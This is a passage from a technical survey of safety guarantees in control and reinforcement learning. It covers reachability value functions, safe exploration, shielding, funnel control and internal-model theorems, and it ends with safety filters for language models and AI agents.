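A later benchmark, *GUARD* (2023), builds on Safety Gym to test more algorithms on a single platform. But *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that many benchmark studies compare only the reward and cost of the final policy, which leaves out any accidents the agent had while learning.

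### Learning the safety value function

Expected cost is a sum over time. The safety value function V is instead the smallest margin along the path, so it needs a different learning rule. Let ℓ(x) be the present margin to the forbidden set, as before, and let x⁺ be the state one step after the agent takes action u in state x. Under the best control,

V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max over u of V(x⁺)}.

The worst margin from now on is either the present margin or the worst future one. An agent can use this equation to learn without knowing the equations of motion. In Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, the agent stores a value Q(x, u) for each state and action. Whenever it observes a transition from x to x⁺, it moves Q(x, u) towards the value given by the equation.

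The equation also has false solutions. Suppose that ℓ is never below −50 and the agent starts with V = −100 everywhere. The minimum of ℓ(x) and −100 is −100, so the equation holds and nothing corrects the error, even for a parked car 30 m from the wall. Herbert and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem when they started from an old value function that was too low. The grid method normally avoids it by starting from V = ℓ, but a neural network starts from more or less random values.

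Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this with a discount factor, building on Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*. One way to derive their equation is to imagine that every episode may stop at random. With probability 1 − γ it stops now, and the score is the present margin ℓ(x). With probability γ it continues, and the score is the smaller of the present margin and the best value available at the next step. The average of these two outcomes is the discounted safety Bellman equation:

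V(x) = (1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ min{ℓ(x), max over u of V(x⁺)}.

For the parked car, which stays where it is, this gives V = ℓ and nothing else.

Repeated updates now converge because each one shrinks the disagreement between any two guesses for V. If two guesses differ by at most ε at any state, choosing the best action can't increase that difference, and neither can taking the minimum with ℓ(x), which is the same for both. Multiplying by γ then reduces the difference to at most γε. Such an update is called a contraction, and repeating it leads to the same solution from any initial guess. Cutting the initial error by a factor of 100 takes about 460 passes over all the states with γ = 0.99 and about 4,600 with γ = 0.999.

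Discounting also makes V too optimistic, because stopping an episode early can hide a later failure but can't create one. The car that is 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, with brakes of 5 m/s², needs 40 m to stop, so its true value is −10. With one-second steps and the equations continued past the wall, the discounted value is −9.3 for γ = 0.99 and −3.0 for γ = 0.9. For γ = 0.8 it is +3.1, which wrongly classifies the car as safe. The error disappears as γ approaches 1, so researchers usually raise γ gradually during training.

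Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, showed that discounting errs on the side of caution if the agent must also reach a target. An episode that stops before the agent reaches the target counts as a failure, so the discounted set contains only states from which the agent can reach it safely. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes an update that is a contraction and does not move the boundary of the reachable set. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the learning rule to the continuous theory by proving that its solutions converge to those of a discounted Hamilton-Jacobi equation as the time step shrinks.

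### What a neural network loses

The convergence proof assumes that the agent stores a separate value for every state. As with grids, this is impossible for a system with many state variables. Fisac and colleagues therefore also used neural networks, on simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. Pandya, Bland and colleagues have since used the discounted equation to train guardrails for language-model agents (*From Refusal to Recovery*, 2025).

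The guarantee of convergence no longer holds when a neural network represents V. Changing the network to improve its value at one state also changes its values at others, so an update may not bring the whole function closer to the solution. Even if training converges, V can have the wrong sign at some states, as with DeepReach.

Hsu and colleagues measured how often their networks predicted success from states where the learned policy then failed. In simulation, this false-success rate was 6.6 and 7.9 per cent for two simple cars, 20 per cent for a lunar lander and 23.3 per cent for a game between two cars. They therefore suggest not relying on the network alone. Before each action, a computer simulates what would happen if the learned policy took over afterwards, and permits the action only if the policy succeeds in that simulation. This reduced the false-success rate for the simple cars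 to zero, which was almost inevitable because the test used the same simulator as the check. On a real machine, the guarantee is only as good as the simulator, so the designer still needs a model of the system.

Such errors arise partly because the discounted equation spreads information slowly. If a robot falls 50 steps after a stumble, it takes 50 updates for the fall to affect the value estimated at the stumble, and each update passes on the errors of the one before. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the network's value with the worst margin over a random number of recorded steps, 100 on average. It includes the network's own estimate at the end of that stretch only some of the time, and less often for longer stretches, which keeps the update a contraction.

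The test used a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, which had to keep its balance or avoid a ball. The network monitors an existing walking policy and raises an alarm when it predicts a fall or a collision, but it doesn't control the robot. The table gives the percentage of doomed states, those from which the robot later failed, that the network classified as safe.

| Task | Chen and colleagues, simulation | One-step discounted method, simulation | Chen and colleagues, real robot | One-step discounted method, real robot |
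|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance on flat ground | 0.2 | 49.3 | 20.3 | 45.2 |
| Balance on rough ground | 6.5 | 59.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Avoiding a ball | 6.1 | 60.5 | 30.5 | 72.2 |

These are missed warnings, not controller failures, and a better walking policy might have saved the robot in some of those states. The improvement over the one-step method is large everywhere, but on flat ground the error rate was about a hundred times higher on the real robot than in simulation, where all the training took place. Chen and colleagues also trained a network directly on the recorded outcomes, an approach they regard as close to the best achievable. On the real robot, it still missed 19.9 per cent of doomed states in the balance test and 23.2 per cent in the ball test. This suggests that most of the remaining error comes from differences between the simulator and the real robot, and that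 a better learning rule wouldn't remove it.

### Staying safe while learning

The robots in most of these studies learned in simulation, where a crash does no harm. Simulated training can make an agent safe afterwards, but it is little evidence that an agent could learn safely in the real world. The convergence theorem for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every state repeatedly, which for the car includes accelerating towards the wall. Ray and colleagues note that agents trained with standard methods that don't store past experience have to keep having accidents to learn about them. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, adds that learning a good value function takes many samples, and that networks can forget what they learned earlier. Both problems make it hard to guarantee safety when the number of attempts is limited.

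OpenAI described the goal of safe exploration as a car learning to avoid accidents without having any. An agent with no prior knowledge can't do this, because its first action might be fatal. Every method for safe exploration therefore gives the agent some knowledge at the start.

Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel proposed in 2012 that an agent should visit only states from which it can return. Their agent starts with a probability distribution over how its environment might work, and it explores only where the probability of getting back is high enough. Suppose a Mars rover could enter a crater with a single way out, and satellite images suggest a 95 per cent chance that it can climb the exit slope. If the designer requires 99 per cent, the rover stays out. It may still drive round to the exit, inspect the slope from above, and enter the crater if the slope is gentle. Moldovan and Abbeel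 tested their method on simulated Martian terrain. They also showed that finding the best policy under this requirement is computationally intractable in general, so their algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to check.

This protects the agent from irreversible states, but not from every forbidden state. For example, a rover could scratch an instrument on a rock and still drive home. Ray and colleagues object that the rule also excludes good irreversible actions, and they consider it irrelevant to many problems outside robotics. The rule also relies on the initial probabilities, so misleading satellite images can lead the rover to assign high probabilities to false conclusions.

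In 2017, Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues instead had the agent widen a region that it had already certified as safe. For example, suppose the car's designer knows only that the brakes deliver at least 2 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car must stay at least 100 m from the wall. It can safely test its brakes at 5 m/s from any distance above 6.25 m, because even a deceleration of 2 m/s² would stop it in time. If the test shows a deceleration of at least 4 m/s², the required distance at 20 m/s falls to 50 m, which widens the safe region.

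That conclusion assumes that brakes work as well at 20 m/s as at 5 m/s. If deceleration may fall by up to 0.05 m/s² for each extra metre per second of speed, only 3.25 m/s² is guaranteed at 20 m/s, and the car must keep about 62 m away. Some assumption of this kind is needed to draw any conclusion about high speeds from a test at low speed.

Berkenkamp and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of plausible motions for each state and action. The range is narrow near states the agent has visited and wide elsewhere. They certify a region if a Lyapunov function decreases throughout it for every motion within the range. The agent then experiments where it is most uncertain inside that region, and the new data allow it to certify a larger one. In their simulation, a neural network learned to balance a pendulum without letting it fall. The method needs an initial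 controller that is already safe in some small region and a limit on how abruptly the unknown part of the dynamics can change. Its guarantee holds only with high probability. Since the certificate proves stability as well as safety, it excludes some states from which the agent could have stayed safe without settling at an equilibrium.

Shielding, which Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a safety filter that operates during training. The designer writes the safety requirement in a formal logic and supplies a simplified model of the environment. The model must include everything that could lead to a violation, but it can omit rewards and most other details. A computer then works out which actions are safe in each state by solving a game between the agent and the environment, much like crossing off states in the example of the car on squares. The shield either offers the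 agent only those actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

In the example with squares, a car at speed 2 with three free squares ahead may brake or hold its speed, but the shield blocks it from accelerating. At speed 3 with three free squares, it has to brake. The agent learns everything else, including which permitted action earns the most reward.

When a shield replaces an agent's action, the designer must decide which action gets credit for the reward that follows. If the learning algorithm credits the usual reward to the agent's unsafe choice, the agent may keep making that choice and come to depend on the shield. The designer can instead penalize the rejected action or credit the reward to the action the shield chose.

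If the model is right, a shield prevents every violation from the first step of training, which neither a penalty nor a limit on expected cost can do. But the designer has to supply in advance the part of the model that matters most for safety. If the designer leaves out ice, the shield will let the car hold speed 2 with three free squares ahead, and on ice the car may be unable to stop before the wall.

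## What a controller must know to stabilize and to stay safe

Every method so far for keeping a system out of a forbidden set needs advance knowledge, such as the strength of the brakes, a bound on the slope of the road or a model that includes the ice. The cruise control needed almost no such knowledge. The table compares what the usual theorems assume for each guarantee.

| What the designer supplies | To stabilize a set point | To stay out of a forbidden set |
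|---|---|---|
| Equations of motion | often only their general form, for example that they are linear | the equations, or bounds on how the system can move |
| Bound on the disturbance | none, if the disturbance is constant | a bound that holds at every moment |
| Input limits | most theorems assume there are none | needed to work out when it is too late to act |
| Labelled forbidden set | none | needed |
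| Measurements | often only the quantity to regulate | usually the whole state |

The entries in the right-hand column are not absolute. Xu and colleagues showed that when a small disturbance acts on the system, a barrier function still keeps the system within a somewhat larger set. But the designer needs a bound on the disturbance to tell whether that set extends into the wall. Measurements matter because a single distance reading is the same for a car parked 30 m from the wall and a car heading toward it at 20 m/s from the same spot, even though the second car is bound to crash.

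### Integral control

Suppose a cruise control accelerates the car at the rate ke, where e is the set speed minus the actual speed, and the car comes to a long hill. The car settles at the speed where ke balances the pull of the hill, so some error remains. With k = 0.5 and a hill that slows the car by 1 m/s², the car settles at 2 m/s below the set speed and stays there for the rest of the climb.

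Integral control removes this error by also adding up past errors. The acceleration becomes

u = ke + m∫e dt,

where m is a second positive constant. The integral keeps changing while any error remains, so the car can settle only at e = 0, and by then the integral term exactly cancels the hill. The error obeys

e″ + ke′ + me = 0,

which is the trolley's spring-and-damper equation and converges for all positive k and m. The designer doesn't need to know how steep the hill is. She does need to know that the disturbance is roughly constant, that the engine can overcome it, and that the accelerator makes the car go faster rather than slower.

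The correction builds up only after an error appears. With m = 0.25, the car loses 1.1 m/s in the first 2.4 seconds of the hill before its speed recovers. If a loss of 1 m/s is forbidden, the controller has failed by then.

### Stabilizing an unknown system

A controller can even do without knowing which way its input pushes. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), in *Funnel control*, a survey of control methods for systems with unknown equations, start from a system with a single quantity y:

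y′ = ay + bu.

The designer knows neither a nor b. If b is positive, the feedback u = −ky stabilizes the system as soon as the gain k exceeds a/b. She can't compute that threshold, but she can let the gain grow for as long as an error remains, by setting k′ = y². If k starts at zero and y at y₀, the two equations combine to give

y² = y₀² + 2ak − bk².

The left side can't be negative, and the right side would become negative if k grew far enough. So k levels off at some finite value. Since k grows at the rate y², this can only happen if y goes to zero.

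The same formula shows how far y gets from zero before it converges. For positive a, y² peaks when k reaches a/b, at the value y₀² + a²/b. If y starts at 1, it peaks at 1.4 when a and b are both 1, and at about 32 when a = 10 and b = 0.1. The same controller brings y to zero in both cases, but no single limit on y holds for every system it can stabilize.

If the sign of b is also unknown, a growing gain may push the system harder and harder in the wrong direction. Stephen Morse conjectured in 1983 that no smooth controller could stabilize every such system. Roger Nussbaum disproved this the same year with a controller that tries both directions in turn. It sets u = N(k)y, where N(k), for example k² cos k, swings between positive and negative values of growing size as k increases. Eventually a swing in the right direction is strong enough to bring y to zero, and k then stops growing.

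Swings in the wrong direction can make y much larger. With a = 1 and y starting at 1, y peaks at 2.3 if b = 1 and at 7.1 if b = −1. When b = −1, the first swing is in the right direction but too weak, and the next one pushes y away from zero before the controller reverses again.

Bengt Mårtensson extended the idea in 1985 to linear systems with any number of inputs and outputs. He proved that to stabilize such a system, it is enough to know the order of some controller that would work, meaning the number of quantities that controller has to keep in memory.

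It depends on two idealizations, though. One is that there are no disturbances. Berger and colleagues give an example with a disturbance that gradually approaches 3. The error still goes to zero, but the gain grows forever, which no real device could sustain. To prevent this, they stop raising the gain whenever the error is within some tolerance λ, so the error only has to approach the band between −λ and λ.

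The other idealization is unlimited input. Suppose that a = 1, b is either 1 or −1, and u can't exceed 1 in size. Once y is further than 1 from zero, no permitted input can bring it back. If y starts at 0.5, a controller that knows the sign of b can still stabilize the system. Nussbaum's search can't, because under either sign y drifts past 1 while the search is still trying small inputs. Adaptive stabilization can do without such knowledge because unlimited input lets it recover from every mistake, but with limited input some mistakes can't be undone.

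### Two worlds and one door

A general argument that safety needs prior knowledge is based on mistakes that cannot be undone. Two worlds could agree on everything a learner has observed, and each could contain a door that nobody has tried. The door leads to a reward in the first world and to a trap with no way out in the second.

Let p be the probability that the learner ever opens the door. Until it does, the two worlds give it the same observations, so p is the same in both. The learner misses the reward in the first world with probability 1 − p and ends up in the trap in the second with probability p. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more, however well the learner reasons and even if it chooses at random.

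A designer can give the learner a probability for the trap. If the reward is 1 and the trap's penalty is 10,000, opening the door is worthwhile when that probability is below about 1 in 10,000. But the learner has observed nothing that favors one probability over another, so the designer's number is itself prior knowledge.

The argument shows only that a learner needs prior knowledge to be safe and also perform well, since a learner that never opens the door is safe in both worlds, though it forgoes the reward. For safety alone, it is enough to know one course of action that is safe forever, as in Lamport's buffer example, where the program can stay safe by doing nothing. A learner without even that knowledge cannot guarantee safety. Suppose the floor is sinking and there are two untried doors, one leading out and one into the trap. A learner that picks the left door with probability p dies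 with probability p in one world and 1 − p in the other.

It also matters that the trap gives no warning, since real dangers often do. The car in the previous section could learn about its brakes from a gentle test, given an assumption that links low speeds to high ones, but the learner at the door has no assumption that links the actions it has tried to those it hasn't.

### Agents that try everything

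Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, turned a version of this reasoning into a theorem about reinforcement learning. They consider agents that are "asymptotically optimal" in every environment a computer could simulate, meaning that the agent's expected future reward approaches the best it could get from its current situation. This standard is lenient, since an agent stuck in a trap meets it if no better policy exists inside the trap.

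Their theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Under these assumptions, for any event, with probability 1, the agent either brings it about or eventually loses every recurring opportunity to do so. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated". They chose that word because a real-world agent that can no longer find any way to destroy itself has presumably lost most of its other abilities.

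The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only finitely often, say seven times, although the opportunity keeps coming up. Now consider a second environment that matches the true one until the eighth attempt and then gives maximal reward forever. The agent never makes that attempt, so it behaves the same in both environments. In the second, it forever misses a reward it could have had, which contradicts the assumption that it is optimal in every environment. The agent must therefore try everything infinitely often. If each attempt at something dangerous carries a 1 per cent risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 1 in 23,000, and it goes to zero as the attempts continue.

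The theorem is strong evidence against requiring an agent to learn to do well in every possible world, but it doesn't apply to agents with a more modest goal. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a Bayesian agent, which updates probabilities as it learns, choosing between two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing before some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns a probability of one half to that step never coming. Early on, trying the second action is worth giving up 0.5. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the second action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. The agent then does better on average by never trying it again, although this means it will never find out if it is wrong.

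They also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human pilot if the task is flying. They prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and stops needing to ask the mentor for help. Because the mentor supplies the prior knowledge, exploration is only as safe as the mentor's choices.

### How many failures learning takes

A learner that can survive some failures can find out what is dangerous after a finite number of them. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) begins with a set of slot machines. Safe machines never cause damage, and each unsafe machine causes damage with some fixed probability on every play. The learner discards a machine the first time it does damage. As long as it keeps trying every remaining machine, it eventually finds all the unsafe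 ones, and it never discards a safe one.

If an unsafe machine causes damage with probability μ, the learner plays it at most 1/μ times on average. With ten unsafe machines that each do damage once in 100 plays, the learner makes up to 1,000 risky plays on average but suffers damage only ten times. A better method might need fewer risky plays, but a learner that has no other information and refuses to discard any safe machine still needs one failure for each unsafe machine, because until a machine does damage, a safe one could have produced the same record.

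Castellano and colleagues extend the method to systems in which an action may cause damage only several steps later. Their learner keeps a table with one entry for each pair of a state and an action. Every entry starts at zero, meaning that the pair counts as safe. It changes to minus infinity, permanently, if the action causes damage or leads to a state in which every action already has that mark. On average, the learner finds all the unsafe pairs within

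(L + 1)(n/ρ) log(n + 1)

trials, where n is the number of pairs, ρ is a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities and L is the longest delay before damage shows.

The car that moves in whole squares has 40 such pairs, and its moves are deterministic, so ρ = 1. With L = 1, the bound is about 300 trials. Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is loose, but a designer who knows how the car moves can find the same unsafe pairs by hand in three passes, without any crashes.

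In one simulation, a robot first learned where it would hit a wall or an obstacle in a small square room. It then reached its goal safely in all 100 test runs, while an ordinary learner still failed in about half of its runs after 50,000 episodes. The comparison leaves out the first stage, which took two million episodes, each ending early if the robot hit something.

The bound also assumes that the learner can try any pair at any time, including after a failure. This is possible in a simulator or with a robot that someone can reset. If the first failure is irreversible, a guarantee of finitely many failures doesn't help.

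### Funnel control

In 2002 Achim Ilchmann, Eugene Ryan and Chris Sangwin introduced funnel control, which keeps an error within chosen limits at every moment for a whole class of systems whose equations are unknown. The method comes from the same tradition as adaptive stabilization and is the best counterexample to the claim that safety needs detailed knowledge.

Let e be the difference between the output y and a reference signal that it should follow. The designer chooses a function φ(t), and the error must always stay smaller in size than 1/φ(t). These limits form the funnel, which may start wide and then narrow. For a system with one quantity and positive b, the controller is

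u = −ke, where k = φ/(1 − φ²e²).

As the error approaches the edge of the funnel, φ²e² approaches 1 and the gain grows without limit. The push towards the middle eventually outweighs any outward push, so the error never reaches the edge. The controller doesn't have to learn anything first, and the gain falls again when the error shrinks.

For example, suppose that x′ = w + u, with an unknown constant disturbance w, and that x must stay between −1 and 1. With the reference at zero and φ = 1, the law becomes u = −x/(1 − x²). x settles at 0.951 if w is 10 and at 0.995 if w is 100. The law doesn't contain w or any bound on it, and it still keeps x between −1 and 1 when w is a million.

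This guarantee holds at every moment and relies on hardly any equations, but it has conditions. The error must start inside the funnel, and the reference signal and its rate of change must be bounded. The designer must know the sign of b, or replace −k with a function that alternates between both directions, as in Nussbaum's method. In larger systems, the designer must also know the relative degree of the output, and the parts of the system not visible in the output must settle by themselves when the output is held steady. A robot that has to avoid obstacles also needs a reference path that clears them by more than the width of the funnel, and funnel control doesn't supply one.

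Above all, the theory assumes unlimited input. With w = 100, the controller holds x at 0.995 by applying an opposing force of 100. Berger and colleagues state this assumption and treat input limits as a complication that reduces what funnel control can achieve.

### The bound that cannot be dropped

Now suppose the input u in the same system, x′ = w + u, is limited to values between −1 and 1, and the forbidden set is every x above 1.

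If w never exceeds 1, the controller can keep x out of the forbidden set from every permitted start, because u = −1 is always enough to stop x from rising. If w stays at 1.5, x rises by at least 0.5 per second whatever the controller does, so from a distance D it reaches the limit within 2D seconds. If w has no bound, the largest safe set is empty, because from any distance D a disturbance of 1 + 2D takes x into the forbidden set in less than a second.

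Better sensors would not supply the bound on w, because even ten years of perfect measurements can't rule out a jump to 5 tomorrow. The bound has to come from somewhere else, for instance from the physics of whatever produces the disturbance. It can limit how long disturbances last as well as how large they are. If gusts of 1.5 last at most ten seconds, with enough calm between them for the system to recover, then keeping x at least 5 below the limit between gusts is sufficient.

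In this example the controller never uses the bound. Pushing back with full force at x = 1 is the best response whether w is 0.5 or 5, and the designer needs the bound only to determine whether that response will work. For a system with momentum, the bound also determines what the controller should do. The car has to start braking earlier if the road may slope downwards, because by the time the controller detects the slope it may be too late.

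When input is limited, stabilization also depends on the disturbance, but less strictly than safety does. Suppose x starts at 0 and a gust of 3 lasts for two seconds. Even with full opposing input, x rises to 4, but four more seconds of full input after the gust bring it back to 0. The disturbance therefore has to be manageable only eventually for stabilization, but at all times for safety. For an unstable system such as y′ = y + u, this difference largely disappears, because once a gust pushes y past 1, the controller can never bring it back.

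### Safety with less than a full model

Several recent methods keep a system out of a forbidden set without using its full equations of motion. In *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems*, Molnar, Cosner and colleagues (2021) split the task in two. They first use a barrier function to choose a safe velocity from the robot's position alone. If h is the distance to an obstacle, the velocity may reduce h at a rate of at most αh. A tracking controller, of a kind many robots already have, then makes the robot follow that velocity. If the tracking error decays exponentially at a rate λ greater than α, and the initial error is small enough given the robot's initial distance from the obstacle, the robot never enters the forbidden set. The theorem doesn't involve the robot's mass, motors or legs. The method steered a drone and a four-legged robot around obstacles in experiments, and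 a Segway in simulation.

The missing knowledge is contained in the tracking rate λ. Suppose the car from the first section, which cannot stop in time, is 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, with α = 0.2 and λ = 1 per second. The safe speed at 30 m is 0.2 × 30 = 6 m/s, so the initial error is 14 m/s. The theorem requires a distance of at least 14/(λ − α) = 17.5 m, so the car meets its condition for safety. But tracking at that rate would require an initial deceleration of 18 m/s², and the brakes can deliver only 5 m/s². The theorem is still correct, because it assumes that the tracking works. Checking that assumption for a car requires knowing how hard it can brake.

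Molnar and colleagues recommend starting with a small α and raising it gradually. In their simplest simulation, a robot avoided two obstacles with α = 0.1 and 0.2 but not with 0.5 and 1. The tracking gain was 1 in all four runs, but 0.5 was still unsafe because the controller didn't account for changes in the safe velocity, so its error didn't decay at rate 1. A designer who assumes that λ equals the gain can therefore choose an α that is too large.

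Amir Ali Ahmadi and colleagues studied how to learn a system's unknown equations by experiment while keeping the system within a safety limit. The learner begins with a set of candidate equations that includes the true ones. It starts each experiment only from a state where the system would stay within the limit under every candidate not yet ruled out. Suppose x becomes ax after one step, x must stay between −1 and 1, and a is between −3 and 3. Starting at x = 1/3 is safe for every such a, and the result reveals a exactly. If a could be any number, the only safe start would be x = 0, where x stays at 0 and the learner learns nothing about a. For linear systems, Ahmadi and colleagues gave an algorithm that either learns the equations safely from one-step experiments or proves that this is impossible.

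An ordinary barrier function needs an invariant set, which can be hard to compute. Liu and Mallada (2025), in *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions*, instead let the system leave the set as long as it always returns within a time τ. Under mild conditions, the distance to the edge of a suitable set then works as the barrier function. The designer only has to find the set, and can do so by simulating many trajectories in parallel.

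The system must not be able to reach the forbidden set during one of these excursions. If a robot's top speed is 2 m/s and τ is half a second, a gap of 1 m is enough. (The published condition is slightly too weak for this purpose. It excludes states from which every input leads to the forbidden set within τ, while the proof needs to exclude states from which any of the inputs in use could do so.)

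Testing finitely many trajectories can also show that the starting points in between are safe, but only if nearby paths can't separate too quickly. Liu and Mallada assume a Lipschitz constant L, so a small distance between two paths under the same input grows by a factor of at most exp(Lt) in time t. With L = 1, that factor is 7.4 after two seconds. If a simulated path stays half a metre clear of an obstacle for two seconds, then paths that start within about 7 cm of it and receive the same input will also avoid the obstacle for that time. Without some value for L, the test covers only the starting point that was simulated.

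### Exact models, bounds and learned values

These methods do without exact equations, but each relies on some information about what can follow from an action. Funnel control relies on a hard enough inward push always moving the error inwards. Molnar and colleagues rely on the tracking rate, Ahmadi and colleagues on the set of candidates, and Liu and Mallada on the Lipschitz constant. "Model-free" usually means free of a detailed model, but all of these methods use a "predictive model" if the term is defined broadly enough to include bounds.

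The example of the car with weak brakes showed that an exact model gives the largest safe set only if the model is right, whereas a bound excludes some safe states but guarantees safety in every case within the bound.

A learned value contains predictions implicitly. In the table of Castellano and colleagues, the value of minus infinity for accelerating at speed 2 with three squares free amounts to a prediction of a crash, though nothing in the table describes brakes or walls. Such a table is enough to choose an action, but it is a poor basis for dealing with change. If the brakes weaken, a designer with equations can compute the new safe set before anyone drives, whereas the table still lists the old actions as safe until new crashes correct it. If the brakes improve, the table stays too cautious, because the learner never retries an action that it has ruled out.

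The table also begins with every action marked safe, so a zero may mean that the learner has tested an action many times or that it has never tried it. A designer could instead treat every untested action as dangerous, but then the learner would need at least one action that someone else had certified as safe.

### Two theorems about internal models

Two older results do not show, in the sense that matters for safety, that every successful controller contains a model of the system it controls, although people sometimes cite them as proof.

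Murray Wonham's internal model principle, from the 1970s, applies when a controller must remove an error completely and keep it removed when the system's parameters change slightly. As Berger and colleagues quote it, such a controller must use feedback of the regulated quantity and contain "a suitably reduplicated model of the dynamic structure" of the outside signals it has to handle. Integral control is the simplest case. The disturbance from a hill of constant slope obeys the equation w′ = 0, and so does an integrator with no input. To cancel a vibration at 50 cycles per second, the controller needs an oscillator at that frequency.

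So the controller needs a model of the disturbance or reference signal, but the model needn't include the car, the engine or the wall. The principle also stops applying once a small error is acceptable. Berger and colleagues point out that controllers that only bring the error within a tolerance λ can follow a wide range of signals without such a model, which makes them much simpler. The principle concerns only the error that remains in the long run, so it places no limit on what happens before then.

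Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem in 1970 as *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. In their setting, the outcome depends on the system's state and the regulator's action, and a good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible by minimizing its entropy. A regulator isn't optimal if it sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes, because always choosing the response whose outcome is already the more common of the two would make outcomes more predictable. If the two responses lead to the same outcome, one of them is unnecessary. The simplest optimal regulator therefore responds to each state with a single action.

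In the theorem, "model" means only that mapping from states to actions. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees has one, and so does a controller that applies full braking in every state. Neither has to represent what would happen if it acted differently. A regulator also ranks higher under the theorem when its outcomes are more predictable, whether or not they are good. If a regulator drives the car into the wall at the same speed on every trip, the entropy of its outcomes is zero, the lowest possible.

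## Safety filters for language models and AI agents

The methods so far relied on a few measured quantities and on a forbidden set that somebody could write down. Language models have neither in an obvious form. A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. An AI agent uses the same loop to act by producing tool calls, which are pieces of text that other software carries out as commands, such as deleting a file or buying an item.

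To put a safety filter on such a system, a designer first has to decide what the state, the input, the disturbance and the forbidden set are. These are the usual choices:

| | Car and wall | Text generation | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | distance and speed | the text so far, or the network's internal numbers | facts about the files, accounts or machines it acts on |
| Input | braking rate | the next token, or a change to the internal numbers | the next tool call |
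| Disturbance | slope of the road | the user's next message | how software and people respond |
| Forbidden set | states inside the wall | texts that a classifier scores as harmful | outcomes such as a deleted database |

Text is easier to handle than the car in one respect, because the designer knows exactly how it changes and the program can stop after any token. Appending "day" to "Have a nice" always gives "Have a nice day". But nobody has a formula for which texts do harm, and the harm often depends on what people do after reading them.

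### A game between an AI and its user

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) describes a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot tells the child to take a bowl, the child may choose a metal one and put it in the microwave. The text of the reply is harmless, but specifying a microwave-safe bowl would have prevented the accident. The paper defines safety as the continued satisfaction of the user's critical needs, such as not being injured or financially ruined. It treats these needs as hard constraints and puts the user's preferences in the objective that the AI maximizes.

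They model the conversation as a game. Its full state includes the outside world, the user's beliefs and intentions, and the AI's internal state z, for instance the numbers with which a network encodes the conversation so far. The AI has access only to z, which changes after each round according to

z⁺ = f(z, a, b, o),

where a is the AI's output, b is the user's action and o is whatever else the AI observes. The designer also chooses a set B(z) of actions that the user might take. The safety value function is then

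V(z) = max over AI policies of min over user behaviour in B of the smallest ℓ(z) from now on,

where ℓ is the margin to failure. This is the value function from reachability analysis, with the user in the role of the disturbance.

The size of B(z) matters as much here as the bound on the slope did for the car. If B(z) includes choosing a metal bowl, the chatbot has to guard against that choice, however unlikely. If it includes everything a person could do, hardly any reply is safe, because someone could use almost any advice to hurt themselves. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that a designer might exclude reckless behaviour, such as a user knowingly taking a harmful action.

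Their main theorem concerns a safety filter that permits an output only if the fallback policy could still keep the conversation safe afterwards. If the monitor finds the starting state safe, z never enters the failure set, whatever the AI's ordinary policy proposes and whatever the user does within B(z). As with the car on squares, this is because a permitted output always leads to a state with another permitted output. The theorem holds for any fallback policy, but the filter intervenes more often if the policy is poor.

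The guarantee depends on the AI's model of the world. The function f must correctly predict how the conversation will develop, and the monitor whether the fallback will work. The failure set in the theorem is also the AI's estimate. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish this "inferred" failure set from the true one, and give the example of a chatbot that makes a racist remark without detecting its effect on the user. The user is harmed, but z stays outside the inferred failure set, so the theorem's conclusion still holds.

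Their equation for computing V has another weakness, because it averages over what the AI may observe next. Suppose that after some reply V will be +3 or −1 with equal probability. The average is +1, so a filter based on this equation permits the reply, although half the time the AI ends up in a state from which it can't rule out failure. To guarantee safety in every conversation, the monitor would have to use the value of V after the worst possible observation instead of the average.

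Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that the failure set could come from rules set by designers, common sense extracted from the model, direct feedback from users, and needs that the AI infers from a user's behaviour. As anecdotal evidence for using the model's common sense, they showed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could recognize a metal bowl in a microwave as a hazard. They expect the guarantees to improve as models do, but acknowledge that filters with learned parts will probably offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, so rare but catastrophic failures will remain possible.

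### Filtering one token at a time

Bajcsy and Fisac set out a framework but did not build a filter. In *CBF-LLM*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2024) built a simple one that uses a control barrier function to choose tokens.

Their barrier function comes from an existing sentiment classifier, a small network that gives a text three scores, for negative, neutral and positive, which add up to 1. They define

h = positive score − the larger of the other two,

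so the "safe" texts are those that the classifier rates as mainly positive. A text grows in steps, so the barrier condition limits the drop in h per token instead of its rate of change:

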